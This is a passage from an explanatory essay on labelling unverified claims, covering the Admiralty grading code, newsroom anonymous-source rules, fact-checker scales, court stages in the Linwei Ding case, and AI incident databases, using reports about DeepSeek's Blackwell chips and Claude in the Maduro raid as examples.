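Some of this pattern is to be expected. Reliable sources do tend to bring true reports, so even perfect graders would often give matching letters and numbers, though they would hardly give three quarters of all reports the same grade. The comparison with the instructor's answers is more damaging, because the officers chose a different letter 15 per cent of the time and a different number 49 per cent of the time. Only 12 of the 695 grades had a number that ranked higher than the letter. F3, the grade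 for the Journal's informants, is a grade of that kind, which suggests that officers rarely gave a plausible story from an unknown source the grade it deserved.

Samet (1975) tested how army captains read the grades. The captains chose which of two camps the enemy was more likely to attack, based on warnings with different grades (for example, A3 for one camp and C1 for the other). They also gave a probability to each grade from A1 to E5. In a third of the cases the probabilities either contradicted the choice or were equal, and most captains were inconsistent at least some of the time. The words attached to the numbers don't help, since officers in tests that Icard collects put "possible" at 62 per cent on average and "probable" at 51, the reverse of their order in the code.

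The most recent evidence comes from *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments* (Kelly, Budescu and colleagues, 2025). Its first experiment had 74 intelligence analysts, 52 Canadian and 22 British, and its second had 175 members of the public in Canada and the United States. Participants saw grades without the reports. Everyone judged A1, A5, E1 and E5, and each person also judged either A3 and C1 or C5 and E3. They rated each grade from 0 to 100 for accuracy, informativeness, trustworthiness and how likely they would be to use it. They answered all but the trustworthiness question twice so that the researchers could check whether their answers were consistent.

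The letter and the number mattered about equally. Among analysts, the effect size (roughly, the share of the variation in ratings associated with a factor) was 0.51 for the letter and 0.48 for the number. Among the public, it was 0.27 and 0.26. For trustworthiness, however, both groups gave the letter more weight.

That equality is a problem for the code. E1 is a "completely credible" report from an unreliable source, and A5 is an "improbable" report from a completely reliable one. If the number is taken literally, E1 should be far more likely to be accurate. The analysts did rate it higher, but only by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the public's ratings showed no significant difference. People seem to have averaged the letter and the number, although the number alone is meant to rate the report's credibility.

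Kelly and colleagues also tested whether a clash between letter and number makes judgments less consistent. A 2023 study by Mandel, one of Kelly's co-authors, and others had found that it does. The 2025 experiments used a new way of scoring the changes between first and second answers, and gave a different result. Analysts were most consistent on moderate mismatches such as A3, less consistent on extreme ones such as A5, and least consistent on matched grades such as A1. Among the public, only the gap between moderate and extreme mismatches was statistically significant. When the researchers rescored the 2023 data, average error was 0.20 for moderate mismatches, 0.23 for extreme ones and 0.30 for matched grades.

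The scoring method probably explains much of the reversal. The old method tended to show smaller errors for answers near 0 or 100, which people give for matched grades such as A1 and E5, while the new one mildly penalises such answers. The evidence on this point is inconclusive, as the researchers acknowledge. The finding about averaging doesn't depend on the scoring method, but it comes from people who saw grades without reports. An analyst with a real report might pay more attention to its contents. The professionals did not do much better than the public, but only 62 per cent of the professionals said they were familiar with the scales.

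### Replacing the code with a percentage

In 2019 Daniel Irwin and David Mandel argued that the code makes subjective judgments look like measurements. Its definitions don't specify how often a "usually reliable" source must be right, so two graders can agree on a source's record and give it different letters. Graders can also protect themselves by choosing B2, which Irwin and Mandel call the "accountability sweet spot" because it presents a report as valuable without making the grader sound overconfident. They proposed that analysts answer a list of questions about each report and then estimate the numerical probability that it is accurate. In 2024 they added that several people could make the estimate separately and pool their answers.

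The 2025 experiments support them on one point. Accuracy was the only quality participants rated that consistently predicted whether they would use a report, which suggests that graders should estimate accuracy directly. An agency can also check percentage estimates against what later turned out to be true, which it can't do with a grade like B2.

Double counting is still a danger with percentages. If a grader raises the figure for Axios's story because of the Journal's, an analyst who then combines the two figures counts the Journal twice. The grader has to judge each report as if the other did not exist, which is hard after reading both.

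Defenders of the code reply that it is quick and shows how far the source is trusted. A duty officer with two hundred reports to process can give each one a two-character grade, but can't write a paragraph or work out a careful probability for each. A bare "50 per cent" could describe a trusted source with a strange story or a known liar with a plausible one. The next step would be to question the trusted source again in the first case and to look for another source in the second. Icard documents the code's failings at length but still regards both reliability and credibility as relevant. His alternative starts from credibility and uses reliability only to adjust it. He also notes that officers in practice group the six levels of each scale into three.

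This is a good argument for recording facts about the source, but a weaker one for reducing them to a letter grade. Speed matters much less to a tracker that adds a few entries a week than to a wartime headquarters. The tracker's editor could give one probability for the claim and write a sentence about where the information came from. Readers then wouldn't have to decide how to combine a source grade of E with a report grade of 1.

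### Informants known only to the reporter

Anonymous sources are hard to grade with the code because the letter depends on who is grading. A reporter who knows that an informant has been right four times before may write B, while an outsider who reads the same story must write F. Both grades are correct, and the reporter cannot explain the B without risking exposing the informant.

The newspaper and its informants need separate letters, as in the grades above, because the newspaper's letter covers only how faithfully it reports what informants tell it. If the Journal quotes its informants faithfully 98 times in 100, a reader can be nearly sure that somebody told the Journal about Claude and the raid, but the figure doesn't measure how often such informants are right.

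The reader does get a phrase about the source's access, which NATO tells graders to consider. "People familiar with the matter" and "two sources with knowledge of the situation" both suggest that the informants were in a position to know, but don't reveal whether they took part in the operation, read a document about it or heard about it from a colleague. Reporters could often add that detail without identifying anyone, and it would help outsiders judge the report even though the source's letter grade would stay at F.

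Under the 2003 wording, the number for a claim that rests only on anonymous informants in the press also cannot rise above 2, however many newspapers find such informants, because editors who have promised confidentiality can't compare names to show that their informants are different people. A named witness or a document could raise it to 1. *AJP-2.1* has no such limit, so an editor who grades under it should say which version of the code the tracker uses.

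## The case for attribution, with a verdict only after verification

Outsiders cannot grade the people who told the *Wall Street Journal* about Claude, because only the reporters know who they are. Most journalists say who makes a claim, how that person knows and what the journalists themselves have checked, and leave the judgment to readers until they can verify the claim. Fact-checkers, who rate the truth of public statements, think journalists should also give readers a verdict.

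### Newsroom rules on unnamed sources

The Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, sets three tests for anonymous material (AP, 2024). The material must be information, not opinion or speculation, and vital to the report. It must be available only on condition of anonymity. The source must be reliable and in a position to have direct knowledge. AP's undated memo *When is it OK to use anonymous sources* words the last test more loosely, requiring only that the source be in a position to have "accurate information", although it mentions direct knowledge as a requirement elsewhere. The stricter wording guards better against circular reporting, because an official who heard about a raid from a colleague may well have accurate information, but a second newsroom that quotes the official has not found a new witness.

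The memo also requires a manager's approval and, routinely, more than one independent source. Reporters should describe the source as specifically as they can and, where relevant, give the source's motive. One of its sample descriptions is "a senior official in the agency directly involved in the discussions", which is much more informative than "people familiar with the matter".

Reuters' *Standards & Values* tells reporters to weigh an unnamed source's track record, position and motive, and to try to disprove a story as well as prove it. They may not write "sources" when they have only one. A story based on one anonymous source needs special authorisation, and that source must be trusted and have direct knowledge. An editor with legitimate grounds can require the reporter to identify the source.

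Newsrooms that follow these rules grade their informants much as a military grader would, but they don't publish the grade, so readers learn only that the story passed. How much weight that deserves depends on how strictly the newsroom applied its rules. Publication has a high likelihood ratio if false stories almost never get through, but the ratio is close to 1 if editors waive the tests under deadline. News organisations rarely publish how often their anonymously sourced stories turn out to be right, so readers have to guess the ratio.

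*Anonymous Sources*, a historical review of a century of textbooks, trade coverage and ethics codes, finds that journalists once scorned attributing claims to unnamed sources and gradually came to accept it. The current norms settled in the late 2000s, after two decades of scandals.

### "Alleged" and the right of reply

Under the AP Stylebook, which many American newsrooms follow, writers should specify the source of an allegation and avoid suggesting that they are making it themselves, according to Writing Explained's *AP Style Allege*. They should also apply "alleged" only to the part that is in doubt. Columbia Journalism Review quotes the stylebook's warning against using the word for an event that certainly happened when the dispute is only over who took part. For example, once customs officers have seized a crate of smuggled chips, a report should describe the buyer as alleged, but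 not the smuggling, which would be alleged only if nobody had found a crate.

Reuters has a broader rule that its journalists must not present an allegation as fact or treat a criminal charge as evidence of guilt. It also tells staff to avoid verbs that imply a judgment, such as "refute", which means to disprove, and "failed to comment", which implies a duty to speak.

Both Reuters and the BBC treat asking the accused for a reply as a matter of fairness. The BBC's *Guidance* on the right of reply, updated in June 2025, describes it as an obligation under the British broadcasting code towards anyone facing significant criticism or allegations of wrongdoing. Programme makers may offer an interview, ask for a written statement or telephone and note the answer. According to the guidance, a reply can also help with accuracy, since the accused may know that a detail is wrong.

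### What defamation law adds

"Allegedly" and "reportedly" give writers little legal protection, though many rely on them for it. Under the common-law repetition rule, someone who repeats a defamatory statement is generally as liable as the person who first made it. Suppose an English newspaper writes that, according to six people, a company smuggled chips, and the company sues. To defend the story as true, the newspaper has to prove what it would lead an ordinary reader to believe about the company, not just that six people said so.

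English judges sort such meanings into three levels, named after *Chase v News Group Newspapers* (2002). An article may convey that a person is guilty, that there are reasonable grounds to suspect them, or that there are grounds to investigate them. The publisher must prove the level that the article as a whole conveys. The levels resemble a status scale, although judges apply them only after somebody sues.

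The Defamation Act 2013 also protects an English publisher who reasonably believed that publishing the statement was in the public interest. Judges assess that belief by looking at how the reporter checked the story and whether the accused had a chance to answer. American law favours publishers more, because a company that counts as a public figure must prove that the publisher knew the story was false or recklessly disregarded the possibility. In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), the Supreme Court said that basing a story wholly on an unverified anonymous telephone call might show recklessness. Newsroom rules on unnamed sources therefore also help publishers prepare a legal defence.

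Defamation law can distort the wording of labels. Governments generally cannot sue for defamation in England or the United States, but companies can. A claim that the American military used Claude is therefore legally much safer to print than a claim that a named company bought smuggled chips, even if the evidence is equally good. If a tracker copies "allegedly" from a press report, the word may reflect legal caution rather than the reporter's doubt about the claim.

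### DeepSeek and the Blackwell chips

In December 2025 the technology news site The Information reported that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, was using several thousand Blackwell chips to develop its next major model. Blackwell was then Nvidia's most advanced generation of AI chips, and American rules banned its export to China. The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* attributes the claim to six people with knowledge of the matter. They said the chips first went to data centres in countries allowed to buy them, where people dismantled the servers and shipped them to China in pieces.

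Six sources is a large number for such a story, but neither readers nor other outlets could tell whether any of the six had handled the chips or whether all had heard the story from one colleague. The other outlets' headlines show how they dealt with that uncertainty.

Bloomberg Law's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) named the source of its claim in only three extra words. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* marked the claim as second-hand but left the source for the text. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports* added to its headline that "unnamed sources claim" the company's involvement, the clearest indication of the three that the evidence was weak.

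Other coverage left the attribution out of the headline or the opening. OODA Loop's *China's DeepSeek Uses Banned Nvidia Chips for AI Model* opens with the same sentence as Bloomberg's story, including the credit to The Information, but its headline states the claim as fact, as The Information's own headline had. Geo News' *Is China's DeepSeek using Nvidia's banned Blackwell AI chips* promised readers "the truth", then opened with unspecified "reports" and the news that Nvidia had responded.

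Nvidia's reply changed even more in the retelling. The company told Tom's Hardware that it had not "seen any substantiation or received tips" of phantom data centres, built to deceive it and its partners and then smuggled elsewhere. It called such smuggling "far-fetched" and said it pursued any tip. That is a statement about what Nvidia had seen, and it doesn't mention DeepSeek. Gizmodo's *Nvidia: Reports of an Elaborate Chinese GPU Smuggling Operation Are 'Far-fetched'* pointed out how specific the reply was. Other outlets made it broader:

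- Alleyne (2025), in *Nvidia Denies 'Far-Fetched' Claims as Chip-Smuggling Allegations Target China's DeepSeek*, turned it into a denial.
- CNBC's *Nvidia refutes report that China's DeepSeek is using its banned Blackwell AI chips* (2025) has the verb that Reuters tells its staff to avoid, and Nvidia had disproved nothing.
- Telecomlive's *Nvidia says China's DeepSeek is not using its Blackwell chips* credits Nvidia with a claim that is not in its statement.

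Readers who saw only the last headline and readers who saw only OODA Loop's would have formed opposite beliefs from the same two sources.

### From six people to a published test

In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model, then unreleased, on Blackwell chips, and that the chips were probably at its data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official spoke anonymously and declined to say how the government had got the information or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) ends its headline with "official says", but the story twice calls this the US government's "confirmation". The official may have known a great deal, but readers had one more unnamed source who gave no basis for the claim and may have relied on the same informants as The Information.

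Better evidence came in November from the published model itself. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* examines the weights (the numbers that make up a finished model) of successive models from four Chinese companies. Developers start training from random values, and traces of those values survive in the weights. The pattern of these values depends on the chip that generated them, so the researchers searched for the hardware and settings that would reproduce it. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, matched Nvidia's older Hopper chips, while both versions of DeepSeek-V4, released in April 2026, matched Blackwell.

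The researchers tested the method on 24 models whose makers had disclosed their hardware, and it gave the right answer every time. Among the roughly 6 trillion combinations they searched, the best accidental match should reach about 8 sigma, a measure of how far a result stands out from random variation. The strongest evidence for each of the six Blackwell models reached between 49 and 1,385 sigma. For the smaller version of V4, the researchers also reproduced the match on a physical Blackwell chip and ruled out the one alternative they had identified, specially configured AMD hardware.

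This makes it almost certain that DeepSeek had access to Blackwell chips when it created the model's starting values. It also supports, but doesn't prove, the inference that the company trained the model on them. Unemployment Labs states that the findings do not show where the chips were, how DeepSeek got access to them or whether anyone broke export rules. DeepSeek could have rented them abroad. The smuggling story therefore still rests on The Information's six people and the official. DeepSeek's V4 report omits the training hardware, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* notes.

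Two days later, the Tom's Hardware headline *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained using...* used the word "allege", although the article described the findings as "strong evidence". In December the same outlet had used "claim" for a story from unnamed sources that no outsider could check. Careful attribution had given the two stories almost the same label, even though anyone with the published weights and the right hardware could repeat the researchers' analysis.

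### The fact-checkers' scales

Fact-checkers object that readers lack the time and skill to judge every attributed claim, and that a journalist who knows which side is right should say so. The two best-known American fact-checking organisations handle missing evidence differently.

PolitiFact, founded in 2007, rates claims on its Truth-O-Meter as True, Mostly True, Half True, Mostly False, False or Pants on Fire (false and ridiculous). Editors vote on each rating. The scale has no rating for unproven claims. PolitiFact puts the burden of proof on the speaker and rates a statement on what was known when the speaker made it. It therefore tends to rate a claim as false if it has no public evidence, unless the editors decide not to rate it.

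The fact-checking site Snopes rates a claim Unproven when it lacks enough evidence to be established as true but Snopes cannot definitively show it to be false. It rates a quotation Correct Attribution when the quotation really comes from the person credited with it. This rating confirms who said the words without endorsing them.

A strict reading of PolitiFact's rule would have favoured rating The Information's December 2025 report "False", because the reporters could not name their informants. Snopes's definition would have led to "Unproven". The November analysis has since made "False" look badly wrong about DeepSeek's access to the chips, while "Unproven" was right at the time.

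PolitiFact has already run into this problem. In September 2020 it gave a Pants on Fire rating to a claim, made by a guest on Tucker Carlson's television programme, that the virus that causes COVID-19 had been made in a laboratory. In May 2021 it withdrew the rating and removed the fact-check from its database pending a review, saying it now considered the claim unsupported by evidence and in dispute. That description was accurate, but none of PolitiFact's six ratings matched it. Most of the evidence that might have settled the question was in China, where no fact-checker could get to it.

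### Ratings that machines can read

Fact-checkers publish their ratings for software as well as for readers. They do this with ClaimReview, a set of standard tags that they add to the code of a web page. The Reporters' Lab, a research centre at Duke University, developed it in 2015 with Google and Schema.org, which maintains shared vocabularies for web pages. An invented entry for the DeepSeek claim could contain the following.

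| Field | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| claimReviewed | The claim in a short sentence | DeepSeek is using Blackwell chips to develop its next model |
| itemReviewed | Who made the claim, and when | The Information, December 2025 |
| alternateName, within reviewRating | The verdict in words | Unproven |
| ratingValue, with worstRating and bestRating | The verdict as a number on the checker's scale | Left out |

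The numeric rating runs from false to true, so it cannot express "unproven". On a scale of 1 to 5, a 3 would normally mean "half true", which is a finding about the claim's content, whereas "unproven" means that the checker has made no such finding. A fact-checker can leave the number out, because Google required only the verdict in words, but a program that averages or sorts the numbers will then skip the claim. If the checker enters a 3 instead, the program will treat the claim as half true. The Admiralty code avoids this problem by reserving F and 6 for cases that a grader cannot judge.

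Google showed these verdicts beside search results worldwide from 2017. In June 2025 it announced that it would phase them out of ordinary search, along with several other little-used features. Fact Check Explorer, Google's search tool for published fact-checks, continued to use the markup. Readers now have to look for the verdicts themselves, but the markup is still useful to researchers and to trackers that want to exchange records.

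### Do fact-checkers agree?

Verdicts are worth more if two competent checkers would reach the same one. Chloe Lim (2018), in *Checking How Fact-Checkers Check*, compared PolitiFact with the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker. Only about one statement in ten had been rated by both. On those, their agreement came to a Cohen's kappa of 0.52. Kappa corrects for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

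A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two checkers would agree on half of all statements by luck, a kappa of 0.52 means they actually agree on 76 per cent, since (0.76 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50 = 0.52. Social scientists usually want a higher kappa before they rely on two people's coding. Lim found that the outlets agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less on statements in the Half True and Mostly False range.

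Sian Lee and colleagues (2023) reached a far more favourable result in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*. They collected 22,349 articles from Snopes and PolitiFact and found 749 claims that both had checked. After they allowed for small differences between the two rating scales, only one pair of verdicts conflicted.

The studies are compatible because they measured agreement differently. Lim, who compared ratings of politicians' statements, treated "False" and "Mostly False" as disagreement, while Lee and colleagues treated them as agreement. Fact-checkers therefore seem reliable on whether a claim is broadly true, but less reliable on exactly how true it is. Neither result shows how they would do on secret military operations or smuggling routes, because fact-checkers mostly choose claims they can check. They would probably agree less on classified matters.

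### Where each approach fails

A report that attributes a claim can be accurate on the first day, before the claim is verified. "Six people told The Information" was true in December 2025 and will remain true even if the smuggling claim proves false. But the attribution has to stay with the claim, and OODA Loop included it in the text but left it out of the headline. According to Poynter's *AP issues new crediting and attribution guidelines*, AP reporters must credit other organisations for facts they have not gathered or confirmed themselves, whether the source is a newspaper or a blog. That rule binds only AP's staff, and any other outlet that repeats the claim may drop the credit.

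Attribution can also create false balance. In *Balance as Bias*, Maxwell and Jules Boykoff (2004) studied how four leading American newspapers covered global warming between 1988 and 2002. Just over half of the stories gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to the warming and the view that natural causes alone explained it, long after most climate scientists had accepted the human contribution. The DeepSeek headlines that set six informants' claims against Nvidia's reply that this was "far-fetched" did something similar on a small scale, whatever that reply is worth as evidence. Reuters itself warns that objectivity "does not always come down to giving equal space to all sides".

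A verdict solves both problems when a checker can examine the evidence. Checkers can now do this for DeepSeek-V4's hardware, so an editor who still writes only that "researchers allege" is withholding useful information. They can't do it for the smuggling route, because the people who could describe it would be admitting to a crime or exposing an informant, or for Claude's part in the Maduro raid, because the records are classified. A fact-checker who rated either claim would have to weigh the same anonymous reports as everyone else, and a "True" or "False" rating would wrongly suggest that they had inspected the evidence.

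"Unproven" is accurate in such cases but too broad. It would apply equally to an anonymous post claiming that DeepSeek builds its own Blackwell copies and to the smuggling claim, which is supported by six informants, a senior official and now technical evidence that DeepSeek had access to the chips. An editor can distinguish them by adding a likelihood, or by stating what supports each claim and what the newsroom checked.

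## The case for status set by fixed rules: courts, investigators and databases

An editor who attaches a likelihood to an unproven claim asks readers to trust the editor's judgment. Courts, official investigators and the editors of some incident databases try to remove the need for that trust by defining each status in advance, along with the event or evidence it requires. Two people with the same record should then reach the same label. For example, anyone can look up whether a grand jury has charged someone without estimating how likely that person is to be guilty.

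Fixed rules also determine when a label changes. A court records the date on which a defendant goes from "charged" to "convicted", whereas an analyst may move a claim from "unlikely" to "likely" after a phone call that readers never hear about.

### What each stage of a criminal case establishes

Investigators in the United States can open a case on very little evidence, so an investigation shows only that officials thought a question worth asking. According to U.S. Courts' *Criminal Cases*, prosecutors who want to charge a serious federal crime normally present their evidence to a grand jury, a panel of citizens who decide whether it is enough to require a trial. The test is *probable cause*, a reasonable basis for believing that the person committed the crime. A grand jury that doesn't find it returns what the Justice Department calls a "No Bill". The defence normally takes no part, so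 an indictment reflects evidence that the defence has not yet challenged.

More than 90 per cent of federal defendants plead guilty. Some agree to do so before any indictment, and prosecutors then charge them in an "information", which doesn't go to a grand jury. A plea is strong evidence, because the defendant admits the crime and the judge must find a factual basis for it. But prosecutors often drop other charges in return, so no court decides whether those were true.

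At trial, prosecutors must prove every element of a crime beyond reasonable doubt, and a federal jury must be unanimous. Courts don't define reasonable doubt as a percentage, but a juror who thinks a defendant is 70 per cent likely to be guilty should vote to acquit. A "not guilty" verdict therefore doesn't mean the accusation was false.

| Stage | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
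| Investigation | Officials have a question | Whether anything happened |
| Indictment | A grand jury found probable cause | Whether the evidence survives a defence |
| Guilty plea | The defendant admits the crimes named in the plea | Dropped charges, and what other people did |
| Guilty verdict | The jury found every element proved | Whether a judge will overturn the verdict |
| Not-guilty verdict | The prosecution failed to prove its case, and cannot appeal | Whether the accusation is true |

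### Linwei Ding and Google's trade secrets

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer and worked on the software that runs its supercomputing data centres. On 5 March 2024 a grand jury in California indicted him on four counts of theft of trade secrets, and agents arrested him the next day. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft*, prosecutors alleged that Ding copied more than 500 confidential files to a personal cloud account while secretly working with two Chinese companies. He allegedly got the material past Google's data-loss controls by pasting it into a notes application and converting the notes to PDFs.

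The press release ends with the reminder that "an indictment is merely an allegation". In it, Attorney General Merrick Garland said "we allege", but the local US attorney, Ismail Ramsey, stated as fact that Ding had been "secretly working to enrich himself".

On 4 February 2025 a second grand jury indictment replaced the first, according to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National In Relation To Alleged Plan*. It sorted the secrets into seven categories and charged one count of theft and one of economic espionage for each. Economic espionage is harder to prove because, under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *23.14 Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)*, prosecutors must show that the defendant intended or knew that his actions would benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent acting for one. The evidence against Ding included his application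 to a Shanghai talent programme, in which he said his product would help China match international levels of computing power.

A jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts on 29 January 2026, after an 11-day trial. It deliberated for three hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Four days later, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, published *Justice Department Marks First Successful Prosecution of Chinese AI-Related Economic Espionage* (2026). The brief credits the conviction to the Justice Department, dates it a day late, and describes the theft as "on behalf of the Chinese government". The economic espionage charge required only that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit that government, which could be true even if he wasn't acting on its behalf.

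Ding asked the judge, Vince Chhabria, to overturn the verdict. On 29 June Chhabria refused an acquittal or a new trial but put off deciding whether prosecutors had proved the intent to benefit China, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). The problem was that Ding had uploaded the files between spring 2022 and spring 2023, but the evidence that he planned to work with Chinese state bodies came from that autumn. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports that Chhabria told prosecutors it was a "real stretch" to read the later intent back into the uploads. Prosecutors answered that Ding had conceived the plan as early as May 2022. They also noted that he had downloaded the files to his own laptop in December 2023, but the judge doubted that they had presented the download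 to the jury as a theft.

On 20 August Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts but left the seven theft convictions in place, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. Such an acquittal requires a judge to find that no reasonable jury could have convicted on the evidence. In the words of The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*, the government "proved a theft and did not prove a state". The ruling doesn't establish that Ding had no wish to help the Chinese government. Prosecutors can appeal against it, though they could not have appealed against an acquittal by the jury.

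| Date | Theft of trade secrets | Economic espionage |
|---|---|---|
| 5 March 2024 | Charged, four counts | Not charged |
| 4 February 2025 | Charged, seven counts | Charged, seven counts |
| 29 January 2026 | Convicted | Convicted |
| 29 June 2026 | Conviction upheld by the judge | Decision on intent put off |
| 20 August 2026 | Conviction upheld | Acquitted by the judge |
| 1 September 2026 | Sentenced to 12 months less a day | No sentence |
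| October 2026 | Ding appealing | Acquitted |

Every entry in the table was correct on its date, but the status of the espionage claim changed twice in 2026 without any new evidence about what Ding intended. The jury and the judge considered the same trial record and disagreed about what it could support. Someone who had read the whole record would have had little reason to change their estimate of the claim's likelihood on either date. For everyone else, the verdict was evidence of what 12 people who had sat through the trial thought, and the judge's ruling was a good reason to give the verdict less weight.

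A smaller problem is that two reports of the sentence disagree about the fine. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives it as $25,000, while Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) gives $2,500. Both report two years of supervised release and restitution of nearly $190,000. An editor who follows fixed rules can take the correct fine from the court's written judgment.

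Reports can also repeat a legal status after it has changed. On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities linked to Ding, including his company, Zhisuan, and the investment firm MiraclePlus. The next day China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) described Ding as convicted of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets, two months after the acquittal. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* mentioned only the theft conviction and noted that Ding was appealing it.

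"Sanctioned" is another status that anyone can check, but officials assign it without a trial. The sanctions law covers foreigners who took part in or benefited from significant theft of American trade secrets. Ding was the only defendant at the trial, so the jury's verdict doesn't show that MiraclePlus took part in the theft or benefited from it.

### Investigators outside the courts

The United Nations sends commissions of inquiry and fact-finding missions to places where no court is likely to act soon. They usually report a fact when they have "reasonable grounds to believe" it. In the UN human rights office's guidance, that means having enough verified information for an ordinarily careful person to believe the fact. The standard is much lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt, and investigators choose it partly because they can't compel witnesses or seize documents.

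The International Criminal Court uses the same phrase, "reasonable grounds to believe", for the lowest of its three thresholds. Judges must meet that threshold to issue an arrest warrant, find "substantial grounds" to send a case to trial, and find proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict. When UN investigators say they "found" something, the standard of proof is therefore closer to that of an arrest warrant than a conviction, even if they interviewed hundreds of people.

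The limits of official findings also matter when they concern AI. In 2021 a UN panel monitoring the arms embargo on Libya reported that drones and autonomous weapons such as the Turkish-made Kargu-2 had hunted down retreating fighters. Many headlines announced the first killing by an autonomous weapon, but the panel had not identified anyone killed by a Kargu-2 operating without human control.

Airwars, a British group that records civilian harm from military action, applies rules to individual reports. It has five grades.

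| Grade | When Airwars uses it |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | A belligerent has accepted responsibility for the civilian harm |
| Fair | Two or more credible sources report the harm, and a belligerent's strikes nearby are likely or confirmed |
| Weak | Only one source reports the harm, even if in detail |
| Contested | Sources blame more than one belligerent |
| Discounted | The dead were combatants, or another party was most likely responsible |

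These rules are easy to apply consistently and don't require estimating how probable each report is. They also distinguish thin reports from disputed ones, which the label "unconfirmed" doesn't. The American-led coalition against Islamic State used a cruder scheme with only two labels, "credible" and "non-credible". It called a report "non-credible" when it had too little information to conclude that a coalition strike had more likely than not harmed civilians. The coalition could therefore call a family's report "non-credible" because it lacked a precise location, even though nobody had found a reason to doubt the family.

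Airwars' top grade requires an admission, so a government that never comments can keep every report of its own strikes at "fair" or lower. If an editor applied the scheme to the claim that the US military used Claude in the Maduro raid, the natural grade would be "fair", because two news organisations reported the claim and the raid certainly took place, and the claim could keep that grade for decades. Counting credible sources also doesn't rule out circular reporting.

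### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database is a public archive of harm involving AI systems. By late 2024 it held more than 750 incidents, drawn from over 3,000 reports, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024). Its editors define an *incident* as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. Because the harm only has to be alleged, a record's presence in the database doesn't mean the editors believe the allegation.

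The second version of the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) appeared on 1 October 2026. It tells editors to admit an event only if it is specific, has an identifiable AI system, and involves harm or a credible near harm. The AI must also pass a "but-for" test, meaning that the harm would probably not have happened in much the same way without it. One source is enough if it clearly supports the date, system, mechanism and harm.

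The wording of a title then depends on who, if anyone, has confirmed the claim. Editors write "allegedly", "reportedly" or "purportedly" for accusations and pending lawsuits. If a company admits an event, they state the event directly but stay cautious about contested causes and harm. If a court or regulator formally finds a violation, they state the finding and, where useful, name the body that made it. If a company settles without admitting wrongdoing, they still call the wrongdoing "alleged".

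Later articles about an event go into its existing record, so a story that fifty newspapers repeat is one incident with fifty reports. Circular reporting can therefore inflate the number of reports but not the number of incidents. A lawsuit, recall or apology over the same event doesn't create a new incident either. In Atherton and McGregor's example, a robotaxi blocks an ambulance, and a regulator's later notice belongs in the same record.

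Editors can also attach an *incident response*, a concrete action that somebody took because of the event, such as suspending a system, opening an investigation or paying compensation. Few records have one, perhaps because institutions seldom respond or because nobody submitted the response, and a reader can't tell which from an empty field.

Under the updating rules, editors revise a description only when new information changes the essential event, the harm or the AI's role. A note about a later ruling is optional, and editors should prefer titles that won't need rewriting whenever a lawsuit develops. This saves a small staff a great deal of work, but readers can't conclude from a missing note that there was no verdict. If later reporting undermines the evidence that AI was involved at all, editors should revise the record and may have to remove it.

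The scope rules matter even more for claims about chips and model theft. Atherton and McGregor exclude events whose only link to AI is that the company involved works in the field. Ding's theft would probably fall outside the database, because he stole AI technology and no AI system caused the theft. Smuggled chips would usually fall outside for the same reason. The claim about the Maduro raid comes closer to qualifying, but an editor who applied the but-for test strictly would need to know what Claude did, which nobody has disclosed.

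### Trackers that use machines to classify

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news articles and sorts them automatically. It classes an event as an *AI incident* if an AI system's development, use or malfunction has led to harm, and as an *AI hazard* if any of these could plausibly lead to harm. It labels other articles "complementary information" or "unrelated".

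American and Singaporean authorities were investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based buyer of Nvidia chips, when the monitor added an entry on it in October 2025. The OECD's entry, *US and Singapore Investigate Megaspeed for Alleged Illegal Supply*, has a summary and an explanation of the classification, both marked "AI generated". According to the explanation, the event is a hazard because the chips are AI hardware that could be illegally transferred and misused, though no direct harm has been confirmed. The entry also has a notice that the information should not be reported as the official view of the OECD or its members.

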